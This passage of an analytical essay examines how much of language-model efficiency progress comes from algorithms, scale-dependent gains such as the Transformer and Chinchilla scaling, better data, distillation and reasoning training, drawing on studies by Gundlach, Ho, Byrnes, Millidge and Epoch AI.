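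Memory is the other obstacle. While generating text, a model stores data about every earlier token, with a separate copy for each of its *attention heads*, the parts that compare tokens in parallel. Multi-query attention shares one copy among all the heads. In its original test, it made generating text about 12 times faster, but it made each training step only about 2% faster and predictions slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues measured gains below 1× because their measure covers training alone. Byrnes credits later designs, including latent attention, with recovering most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. Developers can also extend the window after most of the training, with little extra computation. DeepSeek used a technique called YaRN to extend it from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 further training steps.

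Byrnes thinks long-context methods are very important but doesn't know how to quantify their contribution. Part of the difficulty is that the compute-equivalent gain on a long-document task is undefined if an older method could not complete the task with any amount of computation. He doubts that Amodei would credit long-context methods with a gain of more than 100×, but he doesn't rule it out.

### What counts as a fundamental gain

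Byrnes is mainly interested in an older dispute about machine learning. Some people think researchers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency for a given task, unless someone finds a different approach altogether. Others expect thousands of person-years of smaller improvements to add up to orders-of-magnitude gains. He thinks the history of language models modestly supports the first view, with the Transformer as the rare change of approach.

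In the ablations, fundamental gains are rare if "fundamental" means a change that cuts computation several-fold by itself. None of the components that Gundlach and colleagues replaced within the Transformer gave a gain as large as 2×. Switching from the LSTM to the older Transformer gave about 6× by their main method and 2.2× in single-size runs. But if "fundamental" means any change that helps a model learn more from the same computation, rather than making the chips run faster, such gains are common and mostly small. Normalisation, rotary encoding and Muon are examples, and the ceiling on hardware-specific optimisation does not apply to them.

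The evidence that few individual changes produce large gains is stronger for the years up to 2023 than for the years since. Muon is the only recent change discussed here that has had several controlled tests, and outsiders cannot ablate methods that the leading companies have not published. Small ablations, like the speedrun, can also miss changes that help only in large training runs.

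## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Modelling progress as a steady exponential means assuming that better algorithms multiply the effective computation of every training run by the same factor, whatever its size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training older and newer designs at many sizes and comparing how quickly each improved with size. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with size, and their calculations suggest that the gain from a 2022 change in how developers divide their computation does too. As long as developers keep training larger models, gains like these can look like a steady flow of inventions.

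### How the Transformer pulls away from the LSTM

The researchers trained twelve sizes of Transformer, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and sixteen sizes of LSTM, from about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every model on C4, the web text used in the ablations, with 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as in the ablations, so that no run would stop too early. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

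A fair comparison needs a good LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues started from a strong 2017 LSTM recipe and removed *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a model during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. With plentiful web text, removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size. For each design, they tested eight learning rates at eleven sizes in short trials and fitted a rule for choosing the rate.

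They then took the best loss that each design reached for a given amount of computation C, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a curve to the rest:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times as much computation cuts the Transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To find the compute-equivalent gain, let the Transformer use C_T and ask what computation C_L the LSTM needs for the same loss:

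39.7 × C_L^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C_T^(−0.093)
C_L = 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C_T^1.39
gain = C_L / C_T = 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C_T^0.39

The exponent 1.39 is 0.093 divided by 0.067. Because it is greater than 1, the gain grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation. If the two designs had the same exponent, the ratio would be 1 and the gain would be constant. On these curves, the two designs are equally efficient at about 10¹³ FLOP. The Transformer's gain is then about 37× at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 540× at 10²⁰ and 7,900× at 10²³, so a large company gets far more from the same invention than a student with a single GPU.

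The formula gives a gain of about 7× at a loss of 5.3 and 25× at a loss of 4.4, while the paper reports 7.9× and 29×. The published coefficients are rounded, and solving for C_L raises them to roughly the fifteenth power, which magnifies the rounding errors. The gain at a loss of 4.4 also involves some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that loss, several times more than the largest LSTM run.

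Ho and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave an efficiency gain of about 60×. The fitted gain reaches 60× at about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the two studies' estimates seem to conflict but could both be right for models of different sizes.

Later changes to the Transformer affected the slope much less. Gundlach and colleagues also trained their "Retro" Transformer, which has the four older components from the ablations, at every size. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. Taken literally, that difference means computation would have to grow about five-million-fold to double the modern version's gain. They treat these changes as scale-independent. They also found little difference in slope between the optimisers SGD and AdamW.

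### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a fixed amount of computation, C, can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured large models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as only C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate, a rule that researchers now call Chinchilla scaling.

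Later work traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to how the team counted parameters and trained the models. The team left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up much of a small model. It also gave every run a warm-up period of the same length, during which the learning rate rose to its full value.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this error without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla law gives the true loss for any number of parameters and tokens, worked out the loss of a model built to Kaplan's rule, and asked how much computation a model built to the Chinchilla rule would need to match it. Their formulas give these values:

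| Training computation | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.27 billion parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 222 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3× |

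The two rules agree at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so switching from Kaplan's rule gains nothing at that size. In larger runs, Kaplan's rule makes models too big for the amount of text they are trained on, and the mismatch grows with the size of the run. The gain from switching reaches about 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the new rule is the same at every size.

This may also explain why the error lasted two years. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and that somebody found it fairly soon after that. The experiments needed to expose it were also expensive, because they required many large runs. The formula supports the claim that the error mattered little in smaller runs, since at 10²⁰ FLOP a developer who followed Kaplan's rule lost only a factor of 1.2.

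The calculation probably overstates how uniform practice was, because it assumes that all developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly before 2022 and the new one afterwards.

### The total for 2023

To convert these curves into gains over time, Gundlach and colleagues used the growth in computation used to train notable models to estimate the size of a leading run in each year, then combined the gains available at that size. The total gain over the LSTM is 3,360× for 2023. The first version of the paper gave 6,930×, which many commentaries still quote.

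The switches to the Transformer and to Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The two switches therefore contribute about 1,270× (3,360^0.88), and everything else contributes 2.65×. The 2.65× is almost exactly the 1.33× that the ablations gave for four later components, multiplied by the 2× that the researchers allow for mixture-of-experts.

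A gain of 3,360× over the eleven years from 2012 averages 2.1× a year, but it was uneven. The reconstruction uses the LSTM as its reference algorithm, so it shows almost no gain before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The gain then jumps by about 90× for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and continues to grow as runs get larger.

The total is also well short of the estimate it was meant to explain. It is 6.5 times smaller than Gundlach and colleagues' 22,000× for the same years, and 28 times smaller than the 93,000× that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for all eleven years. Some shortfall is expected because the reconstruction omits better data and many smaller changes. Byrnes was puzzled that the first version seemed to explain all of Ho and colleagues' gain while leaving out methods for handling long texts. With the lower total, those methods could account for some of the remaining gain.

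### Measured progress without new algorithms

Suppose a company switches from the LSTM to the Transformer, trains a model with 10¹⁹ FLOP, and then changes nothing except the size of its runs. If the computation per run grows by 4.1× a year, it reaches about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after five years, and the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises from about 220× to 3,400×. Measured against the LSTM, the company's algorithms will appear to have improved 15-fold over those five years, even though they did not change.

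The yearly rate follows from the exponent:

4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.7

The apparent gain is therefore about 1.7× a year. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 63% a year. The gain is perfectly steady because computation in this example grows by the same factor every year. That growth depends on the budget for chips, so if the budget grew more slowly, measured progress would slow too.

The same models show a different rate when measured against another reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts and compare them with an ordinary *dense* Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. They assume mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain of 2×. The series is then twice as efficient as the dense Transformer every year, so its growth rate is zero.

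The rate varies when the reference is a Transformer built to Kaplan's rule. The formulas behind the table imply that the gain from Chinchilla scaling alone would grow by about 12% a year as runs went from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and by about 60% a year as they went from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP.

These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. A historian can use the comparison with the LSTM to see how much computation the old method would have needed to match today's models. Someone who already trains Transformers and wants to know how much less computation next year's model will need has to use today's method as the reference, because the rate measured against the LSTM can stay high indefinitely even if their own training becomes no more efficient.

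*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, instead estimates how much efficiency would have risen if training runs had stayed the same size. It uses figures for 2017 to 2025 from the first version of the paper. As computation grew over that period, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling roughly every seven months. If every run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Even that slower growth comes almost entirely from the single switch to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be much longer.

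The essay also argues that larger runs make some inventions easier to find. Researchers can miss a gain of 1.2× if they have tuned the old method slightly better than the new one, but they would find it hard to miss a gain of 100×, even with a poor version of the new method. The history of Chinchilla scaling fits this argument, though one case is weak evidence. If the argument is right, growth in computation affects when researchers discover new methods as well as raising the value of existing ones, which makes it even harder to treat algorithms as a separate trend.

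### Whether this explains Epoch AI's estimate

Byrnes concludes from the scaling experiments that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, estimated by Ho and colleagues, is "mostly a weird artifact of their methodology". A commenter on his post was not sure that the method would produce such an artifact, because the data after 2018 contain many models of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same amount of computation, the fit should show no progress, whatever the slope of the curve. The commenter added that the results are still very noisy.

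The objection is sound for a sample made up only of Transformers, because they would all lie on one curve and the year would add nothing. But a little under half of the models in Ho and colleagues' main analysis were Transformers, and their equation gives every model the same exponents. Suppose that the fit settles on a slope of 0.08, between the 0.067 of the LSTM and the 0.093 of the Transformer. Transformers then improve faster with computation than the equation allows. If date and computation rise exactly together, the equation attributes the extra improvement to the passing of time. With computation growing by 4.1× a year, ln C rises by 1.41 a year, so

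apparent growth rate = (0.093 − 0.08) × 1.41 / 0.08 = 0.23

which is a gain of about 1.26× a year from nothing but larger runs. If the fit kept the LSTM's slope of 0.067, the same calculation would give the full 1.7×. In practice, developers train small and large models in the same year, which should reduce the effect.

Even 1.7× is well below Epoch AI's 2.8×, so growing gains alone cannot account for the estimate. The initial jump in efficiency from the LSTM to the Transformer probably explains part of the gap. That improvement was real but happened only once, and an equation with a constant rate has to spread it over many years.

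Byrnes replied that he had accused Epoch AI only of using a procedure whose result is easy to misunderstand, not of making a mistake. He also said that everyone agrees that later models are much better than earlier ones trained with the same computation, and that both data and algorithms have contributed. The dispute is over how much each contributed. Refitting the equation to Transformers alone would be a useful test, though the smaller sample would make an already uncertain estimate more uncertain.

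### How far the curves can be trusted

Ho accepts a good deal of this criticism of his work. In his Epoch AI essay, he writes that statistical estimates like his tend to assume that gains don't depend on scale, and that studies that track the least computation needed to reach a given capability have too little data to detect such a dependence. He finds a few gains that grow with scale more plausible than a long series of inventions. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so his best guess of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, but he doesn't think the two designs look different enough to explain that factor.

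He doesn't regard the case as settled, however. He is reluctant to rely on one paper, which he describes as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", from experiments at or below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³. The gain might grow at a different rate at larger scales. He also points out that AI capabilities improved during the year before his essay without much growth in training computation. Larger runs cannot explain that improvement, though better data might.

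The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. At 10²² FLOP the fitted gain is about 3,200×, so an LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the Transformer. That is more than eight orders of magnitude above the compute used for the largest LSTM in the experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the 0.026 gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value and tilting the curve around that point. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but those curves no longer match the experiments. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total. The conclusion that a few changes dominate is therefore much more robust than the 3,360× estimate.

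A 25% error is far larger than the statistical uncertainty in the fits. The 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001, which would change the total by a factor of roughly 1.4. But that interval assumes that the LSTMs were as well tuned as the Transformers. The researchers found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas years of work had gone into scaling Transformers. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap. For example, the LSTM's parameter updates took into account only the previous 32 tokens, compared with passages of 128 for the Transformer, which might matter. If that hurts larger LSTMs more than small ones, the LSTM's true curve is steeper and the gain grows more slowly.

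The choice of floor matters less. Other researchers' estimates for similar text run from about 1.7 to 2.0, and moving the floor between 1.6 and 2.2 had relatively little effect on the exponents or the total. A bigger concern is that the total joins two curves with different exponents. The loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154) in the Chinchilla law but as C^(−0.093) in the small Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokeniser and different data. That may well explain the difference, but it also means that the part of the total from Chinchilla scaling does not describe the models Gundlach and colleagues trained.

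Independent evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But they also cite Bansal and colleagues, who compared several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer, and found that they benefited from extra data at almost the same rate. Training a few well-tuned LSTMs with 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP would settle much of the question, at a modest cost for a large company.

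### Mixture-of-experts

The zero growth rate against a dense Transformer depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts always gives a 2× gain. Forethought thinks this assumption is wrong, and that Gundlach and colleagues therefore understated their own case.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its small networks, called experts, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure how much computation this saves. They found that the gain over a dense model rises as the share of experts in use falls. For a given design, the gain also grows with training computation, following a power law, as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM does.

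Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time. To test it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, which uses 0.85 billion of them for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss using about a seventh of the computation. This is good evidence for the size of the gain in a run of roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A single pair of models cannot show that the gain grows with the size of the run, so that claim depends on the fitted curves.

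Forethought also cites *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a gain of 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. In both sources, the gain grows with the size of the training run, but the estimates are otherwise hard to reconcile because the second is almost three times as large for a hundredth of the computation.

The 2× figure for mixture-of-experts comes mostly from older comparisons, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise for a fixed number of experts. They accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may give gains that grow with scale, but say these fall outside the period they study. If mixture-of-experts were counted as scale-dependent, the only scale-independent gain for 2023 would be the 1.33× from the four smaller components, or about 3.5% of the logarithmic gain.

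It would also mean that the growth rate was no longer zero. If, for illustration, the gain over a dense Transformer rose from 2× at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 7× at 10²², it would grow by about 29% a year with computation growing 4.1× a year. Some of that growth would come from larger runs of an unchanged design. But Tian and colleagues also found that using a smaller share of the experts raises the gain, and developers had to learn how to train such models well. A rising gain from mixture-of-experts can therefore reflect both new knowledge and larger scale. Comparing models released in different years will not separate the two unless someone also trains the older designs at the larger size.

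## Better data, distillation and post-training

The scaling experiments trained Transformers and LSTMs on the same web text, so they could not measure the benefit of better data. They also left out distillation and post-training. All three can reduce the training computation needed to reach a given test score, and many estimates count them as algorithmic progress.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the performance gains that computation doesn't explain, because much of that improvement comes from better data. He would treat data as a separate input from computation and algorithms. He thinks few recent changes to training methods have had a massive effect. The main ones he identifies are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and *mid-training*, a stage of more selective training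 after the bulk of pretraining. Both, he argues, depend heavily on good data.

Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of AI-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data and each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big AI companies. He thinks people often credit larger training runs with gains that came from data. They could have discovered the mistake by training a model the size of GPT-4 on GPT-3's data, but probably nobody did.

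Millidge says he is drawing on experience and has no detailed evidence. Qwen3's training set was also bigger than Llama 2's, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of data quality.

Millidge's argument also fits some efficiency estimates better than others. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data improves this only slightly. Better data could explain much more of the rates based on capability tests, such as MIRI's 16× to 60× a year or Ho's guess of 10×. Millidge expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, so the switch to better data might look like a loss of efficiency if it were measured on those posts.

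### Crossing old and new data with old and new methods

Millidge suggested training models with old and new methods on old and new data, using the same amount of compute each time. In September 2026, two researchers ran a small version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages shared by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a model trained to recognise useful text.

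They trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and ran further tests using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. A model's loss depends partly on its training text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the six years, or 1.51× a year, and the newer recipes gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year.

Multiplying these gains gives 44×, or 1.88× a year. But when the researchers compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, the gain was only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Changing both the recipe and the data therefore gained only slightly more than changing the data alone.

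This is compatible with their conclusion that the two gains are mostly independent, by which they mean that the benchmark *scores* roughly add up. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection of text accounts for 88% of the variance in scores across the 49 combinations. The rest is noise and real interactions, which are hard to tell apart because they trained each combination only once.

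Even if the points gained from two improvements added up exactly, the compute-equivalent gains might not multiply. Suppose better data adds 10 points, a better recipe adds 4, and both together add 14. If every tenfold cut in computation lowers any model's score by 10 points, the gains are 10×, 2.5× and 25×, and they multiply. If a model with both improvements loses 12 points for each tenfold cut, its 14-point lead equals a gain of only about 15×. Forecasters should therefore use the joint rate of 1.57× a year, well below the usual 3×.

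The experiment probably understates progress in training methods. The researchers gave every model the same tokeniser and a context window of 2,048 tokens, and they did not measure running costs. They also think newer methods mainly help by making very large runs possible, since they keep training stable and save memory. Their largest runs could not show this, because they used about 380,000 times less computation than the DeepSeek model that Scher and Shah used as the starting point for their forecasts.

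How datasets compare also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection, did much worse than OpenWebText, possibly because its patents, legal opinions and computer code helped little with general multiple-choice questions. Programming tests might have ranked the collections differently.

One critic doubts that spending on human experts is an important cause of progress, because companies spend much more on researchers and on computation for experiments. He estimates that limiting each company to about $100 million a year for human-made examples would slow AI progress by less than 25%. He counts inventing a better filter as research, even though its product is data, and he expects AI systems to take over much of the work of making data. His argument is a good reply to Millidge's point about the revenue of data suppliers, but it does not conflict with the 12× gain, which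 came from better collection and filtering of web text.

### Why filtering has a ceiling

Most of the text collections in the experiment were different selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Selecting from a fixed stock has a limited benefit. If only a tenth of the text is useful for a certain test, a perfect filter would cut the text and computation needed by a factor of ten. At 1.51× a year, better filters would reach that limit in less than six years.

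Strict filtering also leaves less text. If a filter keeps one trillion tokens, that may be enough for a small training run, but a run on ten trillion tokens must go through the same text ten times or include worse text. Models learn less from repeated text than from new text. The problem is worse for leading models because developers keep them small and cheap to run by training them on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. The two researchers also suggest that large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, whereas small models have little to spare.

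There is limited evidence that filtering helps less at larger scale. Gundlach compares OpenAI's GPT-2 models with copies that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. OpenAI probably used about 100 billion tokens for each model. Karpathy matched the smallest model on the HellaSwag benchmark with fewer than 10 billion tokens, a saving of about 10×. He needed just under 30 billion to match the largest, which has twelve times as many parameters, a saving of 3× to 4×.

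Better text explains only part of these savings. OpenAI trained on the same text roughly ten times, while Karpathy trained his copies mostly on new text. The smallest GPT-2 was also further from the best balance between parameters and data, which inflates its saving. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at 2× to 4×. He doubts that most progress comes from data, though he finds this more plausible for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. He notes that in tests by FineWeb's developers, the benefit of better text was large early in training, levelled off, then grew again. Its value may not simply decline with scale.

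Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could raise the ceiling by adding to the stock of text. It can be useful even if each token helps less than a token of good human writing, as long as training on it helps more than training on the same human writing for the tenth time. The developers of Kimi K2 had a language model rewrite texts about mathematics and general knowledge. According to a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this worked better than repeating the originals. In mathematics and programming, developers can also generate many solutions and keep those that pass an automatic check.

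Nobody knows how far this can go. The crossed experiment did not test synthetic data, and automatic checks are much harder to devise for essays or business decisions than for equations. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow very rapid AI progress but probably not stop it from accelerating. Even if that is right, the supply of data would depend on better models and more computation, so it need not grow steadily with time.

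### Distillation and the cost of running a model

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ordinary text provides only the word that came next, but a larger model can also provide the probabilities of other words, or a clear worked solution, so the small model learns more from each example. It can therefore perform nearly as well as the large model. It also takes less computation to run, because the computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

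An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Ho's Epoch AI essay, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. That is about 33 times less computation for training, not counting what was used to train BERT, but only about 1.7 times less for running the model. Ho thinks distillation and synthetic data help to explain estimates of very fast efficiency gains, but is not convinced that their effect is large enough, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found fast progress.

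Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the cost of running models falls. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted an equation in which the logarithm of this cost depends on the model's score and the date. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and found that among these the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year.

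Part of that fall could come from lower profit margins. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell by 4.6× a year. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware left 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. The result for competition mathematics was almost the same. The researchers call this algorithmic progress, but say it may include better data and distillation.

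The adjustment for hardware is slightly too large. The researchers assumed that computation becomes 30% cheaper each year, but they cite an estimate that performance per dollar rises by 30%. Using that factor of 1.3 would leave about 3.5×. The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA score did not clearly fall. The researchers also compare their result with another team's 3.1× gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, but that is only about 1.8× a year.

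*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the 3.2× figure as agreeing with estimates for pretraining and gives it half the weight in a combined rate. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence. He attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which small models are trained on the outputs of the best models. As the best models improve, the small ones do too, and they reach scores that used to require a larger model.

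A commenter objected that distillation gives a large gain when developers first adopt it and nothing afterwards. If each new small Gemini model improves on the last by as much as the large one does, the gap between small and large stays the same. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils an older leading model into one with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer, better model into one with 40 billion. Because Bob started from a better model, the two might get the same scores, even though Bob's is 2.5 times smaller and so costs much less to run.

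The commenter largely accepted this, and the two claims are compatible. Inventing distillation is a one-time gain, but it lets small models benefit from every later improvement to the largest ones. Running costs therefore keep falling only while the leading models keep improving, which they do partly through larger training runs. If Byrnes is right, the 3× fall in running costs is not independent evidence that algorithms improve at a constant rate.

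Some of the paper's results fit his explanation. The cost of reaching the highest GPQA scores fell by 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest, and Gundlach and colleagues mention greater use of distillation in more capable models as a possible reason. But the cost of running the best available model rose by 3× to 18× a year as models became larger and produced longer chains of reasoning.

### Splitting the cost of matching GPT-2

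Byrnes uses nanochat, which is also Karpathy's work, to check whether his account is plausible. It matched GPT-2 for 600 times less money seven years later, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. He divides the saving into four factors:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 1.26× |
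| Hardware-specific optimisations | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| All four multiplied | 600× | 2.49× |

The total corresponds to cost halving about every nine months. This is close to the usual halving time for algorithmic efficiency, but it includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Without that, the gain is 100×, or 1.9× a year. Excluding better data too leaves 12.5×, or 1.4× a year, and part of that comes from optimisations that can only improve efficiency up to a limit.

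Only the hardware factor comes from a published trend. Byrnes guessed the others and offers them as one combination that gives the right total, so they show that his account can fit the case, not that it is correct. The crossed experiment gives them some support, because it also found a larger gain from data (12×) than from learning methods (3.7×).

Gundlach made a similar calculation for an earlier copy of the largest GPT-2, which Karpathy trained for $672 in 2024. If the original cost $50,000, the saving is about 74×. Gundlach attributes 10× to cheaper hardware and 3× to using less computation, mainly because of better data and fewer passes over it. That leaves about 2.5× for optimisations, which matches Byrnes's figure, but Gundlach's hardware factor is based on the H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers. If Karpathy trained with 16-bit numbers, the hardware factor would be about half as large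 and the remainder about 5×. Gundlach warns that uncertainty about the costs and the number of passes could alone change the result by a factor of four.

### Reasoning training

Since late 2024, developers have made large gains with reasoning models. OpenAI trained its first, o1, on examples of reasoning and with rewards for good answers. On science and mathematics tests, o1 did much better than GPT-4o, its likely starting point, although the extra training probably added less than 20% to the training computation.

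In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) expressed the improvement from reasoning models as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much as it had. Other tests and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's Claude models, gave gains between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

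The estimate depends on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. It also leaves out other improvements in methods made during the years the curve covers, which probably makes it too low. The gain varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, including one in which models guess where someone took a photograph.

Reasoning models also do better partly because they write more when they run. In the Claude comparison, Ho and Berg found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally, which would be about 3× each if the total is 10×. But even with extended thinking switched off, the newer Claude model wrote two to three times as much as the older one. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore attributes much more of the gain to longer answers. When he plots scores against the number of tokens written,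 the older model falls only slightly below the newer one's trend. On his reading, much of the apparent saving in training is a cost that users pay each time they run the model. *The Price of Progress* gives some support for this, since scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant.

A 10× gain from one change equals about two years of progress at 3× a year, but it arrived over a few months and is weak evidence of the rate in the following years. Developers could at first increase the computation for reasoning training very quickly because it was a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if this computation grew 10× every few months, it would match that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training computation overall, at about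 4× a year, and progress in reasoning might also slow.

### Better models without larger training runs

GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including programming. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift towards post-training. In its rough example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. OpenAI could then improve the smaller model further. Applying the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare.

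If efficiency grows only because larger runs get more out of the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, measured progress should nearly stop when training runs stop growing. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. On the curves fitted to Transformers and LSTMs, tripling the computation multiplies the Transformer's efficiency gain by 3^0.39, or about 1.5. Over two and a half years, that is less than 1.2× a year, much too slow to account for the improvement in those models. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho calls better data the more likely explanation for such gains.

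Scale still matters in other ways. Ho suggests that reasoning training might have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so its value may have depended on earlier growth in training runs. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run, whereas OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore shows that a company can build a better model with a smaller final run, but not that progress would continue if the company's supply of computation stopped growing.

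## Whether bounded gains can add up to a steady exponential

Faster code, stricter text filters and distillation each raise efficiency for a while and then level off, but efficiency as a whole need not. Each 2× gain can be made only once, but if researchers find a different one every year, efficiency doubles every year. The ceilings apply to what engineers can get out of one training method on one kind of chip, so they don't show how often researchers will find new methods.

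Hardware-specific optimisations share one ceiling, the chip's peak rate, so their combined gains in utilisation are bounded. Learning methods have no known shared ceiling. For example, a developer who has adopted a better optimiser can still gain from a better architecture.

### A sum of S-shaped curves

Separate gains multiply, apart from any overlap, so their logarithms add. If E is efficiency relative to a reference algorithm, then

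ln E(t) = g₁S₁(t) + g₂S₂(t) + g₃S₃(t) + …

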